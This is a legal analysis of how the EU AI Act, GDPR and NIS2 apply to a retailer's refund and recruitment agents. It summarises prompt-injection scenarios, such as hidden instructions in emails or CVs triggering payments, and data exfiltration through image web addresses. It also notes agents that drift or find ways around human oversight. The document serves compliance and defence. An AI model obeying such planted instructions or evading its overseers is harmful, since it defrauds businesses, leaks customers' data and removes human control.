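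Checking for discrimination can require sensitive data. A retailer, for example, cannot easily tell whether its agent disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing which applicants belong to it. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which allows but does not require a deployer of a high-risk system to process such data where strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. The deployer may do so only if other data would not suffice, and it must secure the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once it has corrected the bias.

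**Suspending use.** Suppose the share of women among the agent's top-ranked candidates falls from 45% to 20% in the week after a model update, and nobody knows why. The deployer then has reason to think the system may endanger fundamental rights, even when used as instructed. It must stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. In practice, the retailer needs another way to process applications, or its managers will be reluctant to switch the agent off.

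If the retailer instead establishes that the agent has been unlawfully rejecting applicants because of their age, the rejections are probably a serious incident because they breach EU rules protecting fundamental rights. The retailer must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Separate rules govern the reporting deadlines.

**Keeping logs.** The deployer must keep the system's automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for an agent with a memory, because a false note planted by an attacker may cause harm only after the log of the attack has been deleted. But data protection law can limit how long logs are kept. A recruitment agent's logs, for example, are full of personal data, which a company may not keep indefinitely.

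The duty to keep logs covers only those under the deployer's control. When an agent runs on its supplier's servers, the supplier may hold all of them. A deployer that wants to be able to reconstruct a failure should secure access to the logs in its contract.

**Informing people.** An employer must inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. For the recruitment agent, this would include shop assistants who apply for promotion. EU countries may also give workers stronger protection. Separately, the deployer must tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them, so it must tell outside applicants that the agent is involved.

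Article 86 also gives people the right to an explanation from the deployer if a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Giving an applicant only their rank would hardly be enough, so the retailer needs a record of why the agent ranked people as it did and what the recruiter did with the result.

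The deployer must cooperate with any action an authority takes concerning the system. It must also use the information the provider supplies in any impact assessment that data protection law requires.

### Banks, insurers and public services

Financial institutions already have to follow EU rules on internal governance. Under Article 26, a bank that complies with those rules counts as having met the duty to monitor its high-risk AI systems, and it keeps the systems' logs as part of its existing financial records. It therefore doesn't need a second monitoring system, but it still has to assign human oversight, control its input data and inform the people affected.

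Under Article 27, some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life or health insurance. High-risk systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

The assessment has six parts:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system;
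- how long and how often it will use it;
- the groups of people likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- the measures to take if a risk materialises, including a way for people to complain.

The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority using a template from the AI Office, and updates the assessment when circumstances change. The Omnibus reduced this work by allowing deployers to refer to or copy from an existing data protection assessment.

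The retailer does not need an Article 27 assessment for its recruitment agent because it is a private company that provides no public service. It would need one if it used AI to decide which customers could buy on credit. The list covers security only indirectly. For example, a bank that knows its credit agent is vulnerable to prompt injection should presumably include that vulnerability among the specific risks.

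### What every deployer must do

Three sets of rules apply whatever the risk class: prohibitions, AI literacy and transparency.

Article 5 prohibits certain uses of AI. In its guidance on agents, the European Commission highlights the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. A refund agent that invented legal deadlines to make customers drop their claims would be deceptive, but the manipulation ban applies only where the deception causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Losing one €89 refund probably isn't significant harm, so consumer law is the more likely remedy.

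Article 5 also prohibits employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The retailer therefore could not use a tool to detect which of its call centre staff sound bored. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI that generates child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A deployer breaches these newest bans only if it uses a system to generate such material.

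Article 4 concerns AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of literacy among their staff and others who operate AI for them. Since the Omnibus, they only have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. They need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, but a firm that does nothing still breaches the duty. For the refund agent, useful training would show staff how to recognize a hidden instruction in an email and how to pause the agent.

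Most of the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. The best known requires the provider to design the refund agent so that customers are informed that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A retailer that bought the agent does not have this duty as a deployer, but one that built its own has it as a provider.

Deployers have narrower duties under Article 50. They must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and disclose deep fakes, including those of objects and places. They must also disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. This duty doesn't cover a retailer's email about a torn jacket, but it might cover a product recall notice on the retailer's website.

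The European Commission has issued guidance on these duties in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). It approved the content on 20 July 2026 but left formal adoption until the translations were ready. The Commission now offers the guidelines in most EU languages and describes them as adopted.

### No security duty for the refund agent

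None of these general rules requires the retailer to protect its refund agent against attack. The Act's requirements on robustness, cybersecurity, logging and human oversight cover only high-risk systems. If a fraudster hid an instruction in an email that made the agent pay out €500, the retailer would probably not have breached the AI Act, even if it had set no payment limit and kept no logs. Literacy training comes closest to a security duty, but it concerns what staff know and does not limit the agent's permissions.

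Codes of conduct under Article 95 are voluntary, and the Act imposes no penalty on a firm that declines to join one. The AI Office and EU countries must encourage codes under which organisations apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to systems that are not high-risk. Deployers can write codes themselves or through trade associations. A retailers' association could, for example, agree that members will cap automatic refunds and keep agents' logs for six months.

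The Act gives the retailer duties for only one of its two agents, although both read text from strangers and so face the same kind of attack. This is because the legislators defined high-risk uses as those that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, and a fraudulent refund mainly costs the retailer its own money. That reasoning is weaker when an agent can access personal data, because a hijacker could make the agent leak it.

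The Act gives the refund agent some indirect protection through its underlying model. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must manage systemic risks, including those from agentic use. The AI Office is also seeking contractors to evaluate the safety and security of agents, which may eventually lead to stricter rules. The Act leaves EU data protection, consumer and product safety law in place. A leak of customers' addresses can therefore breach data protection law whatever the agent's risk class.

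### When the duties start

The table gives the dates that matter most to deployers, as they stand in December 2026.

| Date | What applies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original prohibitions; AI literacy, in softened form since July 2026 | Applies |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including Article 50 transparency | Applies |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on intimate images and child abuse material; providers of older generative systems must mark their output | Applies |
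| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses such as recruitment, including Articles 26 and 27 | Adopted, not yet applicable |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including Article 26 | Adopted, not yet applicable |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Adopted, not yet applicable |

Under Article 111, if a high-risk system reached the market or entered service before the high-risk rules began to apply, its provider and deployer come under those rules only once its design changes significantly. For Annex III systems, the cut-off now appears to be 2 December 2027. The Commission's May draft gives 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus has since replaced that date. The prohibitions apply to all systems, regardless of when they were introduced.

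If the retailer's recruitment agent is in service by November 2027, the retailer could therefore avoid the Article 26 duties until the agent's design changes significantly. The Act does not define a significant change in design. It does define "substantial modification", which covers unplanned changes that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose, and the two phrases probably mean much the same.

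For most agents, this relief is unlikely to last, because suppliers replace the underlying model, add tools and rewrite instructions, often several times a year. A minor update might not end the relief, but a new model that ranks candidates differently, or a new power to reject them without review, might well end it. The retailer would also have to prove how its agent was configured on the cut-off date, which requires a dated record of the model version, tools and settings. Preparing for Article 26 may be easier than showing that the exception still applies.

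### The arguments for and against the delay

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them by sixteen months and the high-risk rules for regulated products by twelve months.

The best argument for the delay is that companies lacked the technical standards they needed. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out only in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Providers can comply without standards, but they have to work out for themselves what general requirements such as robustness mean, and they get no legal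 presumption of compliance.

The guidance was also late. When the Commission published its draft on classification, companies had eleven weeks until the original start date and still did not know for certain which systems would be high-risk. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that this lag played a key role in speeding the Omnibus through. More than 110 EU-based businesses were among those that had lobbied for a two-year pause, but the delay they got was shorter.

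An argument against the delay is that it harms the people the rules are meant to protect. Until December 2027, Article 26 does not give an applicant whom an agent ranks last the right to know that an agent was involved, and the Act does not require employers to suspend a recruitment system because its results look discriminatory. Data protection and equality law offer some protection in the meantime. The delay will also have effects after that date, because Article 111 lets every system that enters service in the extra sixteen months stay outside the rules until its design changes. McKinsey's figures suggest that many large companies will adopt agents during that period.

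The shortage of standards is also a weaker reason for postponing the deployers' duties than the providers'. An employer needs no technical standard to tell applicants about an agent, keep its logs or put a competent person in charge, so the legislators could have started these duties on time. It would have been harder to start the duties to follow the instructions for use and to use them for monitoring, because providers do not yet have to supply instructions that meet the Act's requirements. A partial start would have protected applicants sooner but made the timetable more complicated.

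The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. If the remaining standards are late again, providers will face much the same problem in December 2027 as they would have faced in August 2026.

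## When does a deployer take on a provider's duties?

A retailer that buys a recruitment agent mainly has to follow the provider's instructions for using it. If the retailer becomes the provider, it must itself make the agent secure and robust and write the instructions.

A firm that builds its own agent on a bought model and runs it under its own name is the system's provider from the start. A firm that buys a finished agent can become a provider later, through Article 25. Once the high-risk rules apply, it will make a deployer the provider of a high-risk system if the deployer:

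- puts its own name or trademark on a system that is already high-risk;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards; or
- changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

In all three cases, the resulting system is high-risk. A retailer that puts its own logo on a refund agent it bought therefore takes on no provider duties under Article 25 if the agent is not high-risk. The text in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy also lets the parties agree by contract that someone else keeps the provider's obligations, but only in the rebranding case.

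A substantial modification is an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A change counts as unplanned if the provider did not foresee it in its initial conformity assessment, the process of showing that a system meets the high-risk requirements. The changes a deployer can safely make therefore depend on what the provider documented before the sale. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to list any changes the provider planned, so a buyer can check them before signing.

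### Four changes a retailer might make

There is little official guidance yet on when a deployer takes on a provider's duties. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) reported that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. The paper is from CERRE, a Brussels think tank, and belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. It applies the rules to examples, including a retailer that buys a recruitment tool.

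**Writing a system prompt.** A system prompt is the set of standing instructions given to a model with every task. If the retailer uses one to instruct a refund agent it bought to be polite and refuse claims after 30 days, its legal position doesn't change. But suppose the retailer licenses a general-purpose system and writes a template that feeds it a job description and a batch of CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. Schnurr concludes that this makes the retailer the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has made no technical change to the system. A few lines of text can have this effect because they can give the system a new purpose.

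Changing the settings of a bought recruitment agent is harder to classify. Schnurr gives the example of an HR department that adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own interface. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. If the provider assessed the full range of settings, the change should not count as a substantial modification. If it assessed only the default, the deployer may have made one without knowing it.

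Suppose the retailer bought its refund agent as a system that only answers questions, then connected it to a payment tool. This change greatly increases the risk of fraud, but the retailer remains a deployer. The rule on substantial modification covers only systems that are already high-risk, and paying refunds is not a high-risk purpose.

Connecting the same tool to the recruitment agent, for example to reimburse applicants' train fares, could change the retailer's role. A hidden instruction in a CV could then trigger a payment, a risk the provider probably never considered when it assessed the agent's security. Schnurr lists new tools among the changes that can affect compliance, and suggests borrowing a test from the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The test is whether a software update opens new routes of attack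 or makes known risks more likely or more harmful. Under that test, adding a payment tool would probably count as a substantial modification.

A firm that fine-tunes a model, meaning it trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data, may become the provider of the model, of the system, or of neither. Nannini and colleagues report that, under the European Commission's guidelines, the firm becomes the model's provider if fine-tuning uses more than one third of the computing power that went into the original training. If the original training took three million chip-hours, the firm would have to use more than one million. A retailer that fine-tunes a model on 50,000 old customer emails will use far less. The threshold is not legally binding, and critics call it both too broad and too narrow.

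A small amount of fine-tuning can still change a high-risk system. If the retailer trains its recruitment agent on its own past hiring decisions, the agent may become less accurate for some groups of applicants. Schnurr treats routine retraining on the latest twelve months of applications as an open case, because performance may shift slightly between groups even when the new data are of the same kind. The retailer could therefore become the provider of the recruitment system even if its fine-tuning is far below the threshold for becoming a model provider.

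Under the Commission's draft reading, a general assistant marketed for every kind of office work is already high-risk, and a retailer that uses it to rank job applicants is only its deployer. The case is harder if the provider has clearly excluded hiring. Schnurr describes HR staff who rank candidates by hand but ask a general assistant to summarise CVs, and sometimes to compare candidates' skills and degrees. He finds it unclear whether this makes the employer a provider, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers.

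The Act's wording supports both sides. It has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use outside the purpose the provider specifies. On this reading, a manager who pastes in 50 CVs misuses the product without changing its purpose. But Article 25 names deployers among those who can modify a purpose, and deployers seldom write a product's sales material, so some kinds of use must count as modifying it. A sensible test would be whether the company decided on the use. The company would then become a provider if it saved a ranking template or instructed all its recruiters to use the product this way, but not if one employee breached company policy.

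That test fails when nobody decides to change the system's purpose. For example, a general agent told to clear the recruitment inbox might begin sorting applicants on its own. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to such cases because it rests on the assumption that someone chose the new purpose.

### What Article 15 requires of the new provider

A company that becomes the provider of a high-risk system must assess its conformity, register it, run a quality management system and keep the technical documentation for ten years. If the system is a recruitment agent, the company can do the assessment without an outside body. Article 15 sets the security and robustness requirements, which apply for the system's whole life.

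The provider must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum. The retailer might report how often the recruitment agent shortlists applicants whom experienced recruiters also chose.

The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those caused by interaction with people and other systems. For example, if a CV file will not open, the agent should pass it to a recruiter rather than rank the applicant last. The Act lists backups and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make the system resilient.

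If a system keeps learning while in use, its provider must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape later inputs. Suppose the retailer can hire only people the agent shortlisted, and the agent learns from the records of those hired. Those records would then appear to confirm an early preference for former supermarket staff.

Finally, the system must resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack:

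- **Data poisoning:** someone tampers with the training data, for example by adding false records of successful hires.
- **Model poisoning:** someone tampers with a pre-trained component before the provider uses it.
- **Adversarial inputs:** someone designs an input to make the model err, such as a CV with a hidden sentence.
- **Confidentiality attacks:** someone extracts protected information, such as earlier applicants' details.

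The list also includes flaws in the model. Article 15 does not name prompt injection, but the general duty to resist attempts to alter outputs would cover it, even if a lawyer objected that a model that follows a hidden instruction has made no mistake.

The measures must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so the Act does not require a model that nobody can fool. Nannini and colleagues conclude that for agents with tools, the requirement points to access limits enforced outside the model. A provider that relied only on a system prompt instruction to ignore suspicious text would have a weak case for compliance.

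### Unfinished standards

A harmonised standard would give providers more detail on what "appropriate" means. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews a finished standard against the Act before publishing the reference that gives the standard legal effect.

EN 18286, which covers providers' quality management systems, is the only harmonised standard in effect for the EU AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It describes how a provider should organise its work and leaves the technical detail of security to other standards.

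The most important standard for security is prEN 18282, which is still a draft. The text, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), went out for comment in May and carries a warning that it may not yet be called a European Standard. The German consultation, on DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), closed on 15 July. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), on risk management, and its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on logging, also went out for comment in May.

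In its *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN-CENELEC set a target of the last quarter of 2026 for the standards, gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts, and allowed drafts to skip the final vote after a positive consultation. However, the catalogue entry for its cybersecurity draft gives a publication date of 12 January 2027. The quality management standard took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would take effect in mid-April 2027, less than eight months before the rules for recruitment systems apply.

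Under the draft, a provider describes the system's circumstances, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, selects measures, tests them and documents the results, in that sequence. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in writing. The draft leaves ordinary IT security to other standards, so following it would not have protected the laptops at Binance.

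Unlike Article 15, the draft names prompt injection. It separates direct injection, in which an attacker types instructions to the system, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants them in material the system will read. However, its clause on threats to generative models fills only about one of the twelve pages on protective measures. Nannini and colleagues note that recent research on attacks against agents came too late for the January working drafts they studied. They also cite The Future Society, a policy organisation, which expects the standards to fall short on agents.

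A firm can already use the draft. It covers high-risk systems but states that it can apply to others, so the retailer could follow its steps for the refund agent.

### What suppliers must hand over

A new provider has to prove things about a system that other companies largely built. Its rights under the Act depend on whether it is dealing with the model maker, the original system provider or another supplier.

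Article 53 requires the makers of general-purpose models to supply technical documentation, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. These duties already apply, and the delay to the high-risk rules does not affect them. The documentation for outside companies is meant for firms that build systems on the model, so a retailer that only uses a finished product is not entitled to it. Nannini and colleagues add that a company building an agent must obtain this documentation and account for the model's known limitations in its own risk management.

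The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for model makers to show that they meet these duties. AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere among the signatories. The makers of the most capable models also use the Code for their safety and security duties. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, state that such codes give no presumption of conformity, so the Code's legal effect is limited. A signature also covers only the model, so it is not evidence that the retailer's agent, with its own tools and data, is secure.

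The original system provider has different duties. When a deployer takes over under Article 25, the original company stops being the provider of that specific system but must cooperate closely with its successor. The Omnibus spelled out in July 2026 what this includes, where relevant:

- enough technical documentation to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and ways the system fails;
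- targeted technical access, including for testing.

The new wording is law, but like the rest of Article 25 it does not apply yet. Under a large exception, the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A retailer that uses an assistant to rank applicants, against the assistant's terms, could therefore take on all the provider's duties with no right to the original provider's help. The exception does not seem to cover a system that was already high-risk when sold, because using it would not change it into a high-risk one.

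Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts to agree in writing on the information, access and help the provider needs to comply. Since July the text has expressly included suppliers of AI models. The exemption for free and open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models, so a retailer that downloads an open model may need an agreement with a developer it has had no contact with.

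Schnurr points out two further gaps in the Act. The rule on written agreements lacks the exception for companies that forbid high-risk use, so it is unclear whether such a company must still help when its product becomes part of a high-risk system. The Act also does not appear to require a deployer that modifies a system to tell the original provider, which could then send out an update it never tested on the modified version. A contract can settle both points more reliably than the Act's current text.

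### Drift that nobody can trace

An agent's behaviour can also shift while it runs, without anyone deliberately changing the system. Nannini and colleagues argue that such shifts make compliance impossible for some high-risk agents.

They accept that much variation in an agent's behaviour is harmless. An agent that picks tools from a documented list, or looks up documents to answer a question, behaves as its provider planned. If the agent keeps training on new data, the resulting change may be a substantial modification unless the provider assessed it beforehand. They are mainly concerned about behaviour nobody planned. For example, an agent might combine its tools in a new way, build up a memory that alters its decisions over months, or find a way around human oversight.

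Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider must compare the agent with the version it assessed to know whether a modification is substantial. If the provider cannot detect or describe the drift, it cannot make this comparison, and so cannot show that the agent still meets the requirements on accuracy, robustness, logging, human oversight and monitoring after sale. They conclude that such an agent cannot lawfully go on the EU market. As a minimum, they propose regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, continuous comparison with the assessed version, and alarms that trigger a new assessment.

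They call this the current legal position, but the requirements did not yet apply to new systems when they wrote in April 2026. The Omnibus has since moved the start date for recruitment agents to December 2027, and the transitional relief could delay the requirements further. Under the Omnibus's recitals, if one unit of a system is lawfully on the market before the cut-off, later units of the same type share the relief as long as the design stays unchanged. Drift in behaviour is arguably not a change in design, so an older type of agent could drift for years without having to meet the requirements.

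For agents that do fall under the rules, the best reply to the argument is that the Act allows planned changes. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. For example, a provider could state that its recruitment agent will learn from recruiters' corrections, use only six named tools, and keep its error rates for men and women within two percentage points of each other. As long as the agent stays within those limits, its learning needs no new assessment. Schnurr also reads the allowance this way, and adds that changes beyond the assessed limits could create new risks.

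The allowance covers drift only if the provider can measure it, because nobody can show that an untraceable change stayed within a limit. Nannini and colleagues are right about this, but their conclusion may apply to fewer agents than they suggest. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, and a provider that reruns the same 200 test applications every week could detect a harmful shift without being able to explain it. The provider can also reduce the scope for drift by fixing the model version, limiting the tools and clearing the memory after each vacancy. Their argument is strongest when applied to groups of agents with lasting memories, for which, they note, no adequate published evaluation methods exist.

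Drift alone probably does not turn a deployer into a provider. Article 25 applies to those who "make" a substantial modification, and a retailer that leaves a bought agent as delivered has made none. The answer could differ if the retailer switched on a memory feature that the provider had told it to leave off.

Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that the person overseeing an AI system can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically prevent. Horion, the lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, stresses that a provider's decision on whether its system is high-risk can affect downstream companies that modify or rebrand it.

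Schnurr's concern is almost the opposite of Nannini and colleagues'. He fears that a broad reading of substantial modification would discourage companies from improving their systems, and he wants it to exclude routine updates. Because many small updates could add up to a different system, he suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reassessment of their combined effect. This would catch gradual change at a lower cost than a new assessment after every update, but it would still require records of how the system originally behaved.

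Even good records for each system may not be enough when several work together. In Schnurr's example, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' surgical risk and another to alert staff if they deteriorate afterwards. A planned update improves the risk scores, but the unchanged alert system was tested on the old scores and may now perform worse. The retailer could face the same problem if one vendor's agent extracts qualifications from CVs and another's ranks the applicants. Only the retailer sees both agents, so it should test them together whenever either vendor releases an update.

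## Which other EU laws impose security duties on firms that use agents?

Other EU laws set security duties for the retailer's refund agent, even though the AI Act sets none. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires the retailer to secure the agent, because it handles customers' names, addresses and orders. Three cybersecurity laws add duties for firms that work in critical sectors, provide financial services or sell software. None of these four laws depends on the AI Act's risk classes.

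| Law | Covered firms | Core security duty | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Almost any organisation that processes personal data, and suppliers that process it for others | Security appropriate to the risk to people | 25 May 2018 |
| NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors | Manage cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers | 18 October 2024, through national laws, some of them late or missing |
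| Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 | Certain digital businesses under NIS2, such as cloud providers and online marketplaces | Detailed versions of the NIS2 measures | 7 November 2024 |
| DORA | Banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial companies | Manage and test technology risks, and control suppliers by contract | 17 January 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers, importers and distributors of digital products | Secure design and security updates | 11 September 2026 for reporting; 11 December 2027 for most duties |

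A firm can begin to work out which of these laws apply by listing its agent's external actions and data flows, the systems the agent connects to and the people it affects. Nannini and colleagues regard this inventory as the provider's most basic task. *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026), a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, recommends the same starting point to in-house lawyers and security teams.

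### The GDPR's security duty

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The retailer is the controller for both of its agents. A software company that hosts the refund agent and receives customers' emails on its servers is normally a processor. If the company only sells software that runs on the retailer's machines, and never sees the data, it is neither, even though it is the provider under the AI Act.

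Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to take measures appropriate to the risk to people, considering the state of the art, the cost and the nature of the processing. Where appropriate, these include encryption, systems that stay confidential and available, a way to restore data after an incident, and regular tests of whether the measures work. The article doesn't mention AI, so the retailer has to work out how it applies to an agent.

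In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a leak does not in itself prove a breach of Article 32 of the GDPR. It also held that the controller must prove its security measures were appropriate. A retailer that had never tested its agent with hostile emails would have little evidence that they were.

The duty protects personal data but not the retailer's money. Article 32 clearly applies if a hidden instruction makes the agent email one customer's address to another, but the GDPR may not apply if the agent only pays a fraudster €500 without altering any customer's records. This gap is small in practice, because an agent that strangers can manipulate into making a payment can usually be manipulated into accessing the order database too.

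### What data protection authorities expect of agents

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has published some of the most detailed official guidance on the subject. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) describes, for example, how an agent can leak data without sending a message. An attacker hides an instruction telling the agent to load an image from the attacker's server and add confidential details to the image's web address. The attacker then reads the details in the server's log.

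The AEPD's clearest design advice is the "Rule of 2", which security engineers first used for web browsers. An agent should never combine these three things without supervision: reading unchecked material, access to sensitive information, and the power to act automatically. For example, the AEPD says that an email agent that accepts any email, can search the user's files and sends replies by itself is a configuration "that should not be allowed".

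The retailer's refund agent has the same configuration, because it reads strangers' emails, looks up their orders and pays out money. The retailer could comply by having an employee release every refund. It could also separate the component that reads emails from the one that pays, and pass only a few fixed fields between them. The paying component would still have both access to order data and the ability to pay, so the AEPD would expect the retailer to guarantee the integrity of the information that component receives. Restricting that information to fixed fields would help considerably.

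Requiring approval only for refunds above €200 would not satisfy the rule, because the agent would still pay smaller refunds unsupervised. The rule may be too strict for a retailer that pays thousands of small refunds a week under a firm cap. The AEPD presents it as a starting point for analysis, and the guidance is not binding, so a retailer can depart from it. A retailer that does so should record why the cap and its other controls make the remaining risk acceptable.

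An agent's memory needs similar care. In another of the AEPD's examples, a customer service agent stores details of each case in one shared memory, and a customer extracts details about other customers by asking a series of innocent-looking questions. Separating the memory by case or by user would prevent most of these leaks.

In October 2026 the Spanish authority followed up with ten rules for individuals. The AEPD's *Asistentes y agentes de IA* recommends read-only access where possible, access to one folder instead of a whole account, and regular reviews of what an agent can reach. *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the advice also matters to employers. Staff should use only assistants their organisation has authorised, and should not connect work email to a personal AI account. The retailer therefore has to decide which assistants to authorise, and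 it remains responsible for client data that an employee enters into an unauthorised one.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has taken up agents more recently. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), dated 4 December, announces that several technology companies have dropped plans to train models on private messages that agents can reach. The statement concerns training and sets no security standard for deployers. But it raises a problem for any employer with an inbox agent, because the people who write in probably don't know an agent will read their messages. The regulator is still examining other issues with agents, and its views matter to a retailer with a subsidiary in Dublin.

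The EDPB (2026), the board of national data protection authorities, promised in its annual report to publish joint guidelines with the Commission during 2026 on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together. These EU-wide guidelines do not appear to be out yet.

### Impact assessments, suppliers and automated decisions

Under Article 35 of the GDPR, a controller must carry out an impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The AEPD does not think every agent needs an assessment, but a company that adds an agent to a process it has already assessed should review that assessment. The recruitment agent almost certainly needs one, because it systematically evaluates people and its output leads to significant decisions about them. For the refund agent, regulators list nine risk criteria, and processing that meets two of them usually requires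 an assessment. The criteria include innovative technology and large-scale processing, so a retailer with €4 billion in turnover should probably assess its refund agent.

Article 28 governs processors. The retailer may use only those that offer sufficient guarantees of security, and needs a contract that makes the processor:

- follow the retailer's documented instructions;
- secure the data and help the retailer meet its own duties;
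- obtain permission before it brings in another processor;
- delete or return the data at the end;
- accept audits.

Agents make this harder because they can choose which services to call. Suppose the refund agent receives an email in Polish and sends it to an online translation service that nobody at the retailer has heard of. The retailer may then have disclosed a customer's data to a company it has no contract with. Iglesias (2026), in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, highlights that under the Spanish guidance the controller must design and document the data flows. The AEPD also recommends a list of approved services, which would stop the agent from calling any others.

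Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rejecting a job applicant generally has a significant enough effect, but refusing an €89 refund probably doesn't. Such decisions are allowed, with safeguards, if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

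An employer cannot avoid Article 22 just by having a recruiter click "confirm". In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning probably applies to an AI agent's ranking of job applicants. The AEPD suggests checking whether the reviewer has the authority to change the outcome, the training and information to judge it, freedom from pressure, and enough time for each case. It also warns organisations against blaming the reviewer for faults in the system's design, since the controller must still choose and set up the agent carefully.

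These rules apply to recruitment agents now, while the AI Act's duties for deployers do not apply until December 2027. A regulator can intervene before an AI tool has ranked any applicants. The AEPD's *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA* (2026), a September press release, announced a formal warning to a company about its possible use of an AI tool to screen and evaluate CVs.

### NIS2 and critical sectors

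NIS2, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, covers sectors such as energy, transport, health, food, public administration and digital services. With some exceptions, it applies only to medium-sized and larger organisations, generally those with 50 or more employees.

Ordinary retail is not on the list, so a company that only sells its own clothes online is outside NIS2. If it also lets other traders sell to consumers through its website, it runs an online marketplace, which the directive covers. Its duties then extend to the systems it uses for its own operations, so they would cover the refund agent even if that agent only handled refunds for the retailer's own jackets.

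Article 21 requires organisations to take appropriate and proportionate measures against cybersecurity risks. The ten minimum measures include incident handling, backups, staff training, encryption, access control, multi-factor authentication and security in buying and maintaining software. Organisations must also assess whether their measures work. The minimum measures also cover asset management, which may be one of the most useful for agents because a company cannot restrict an agent it does not know it has.

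The list also includes supply-chain security. An organisation has to consider each direct supplier's vulnerabilities and the quality of its products and security practices. The retailer would need to ask its software supplier how it tests the refund agent against prompt injection, and who else can change the agent's instructions. The model maker is usually the software supplier's own supplier, so the retailer would have to reach it through the software supplier.

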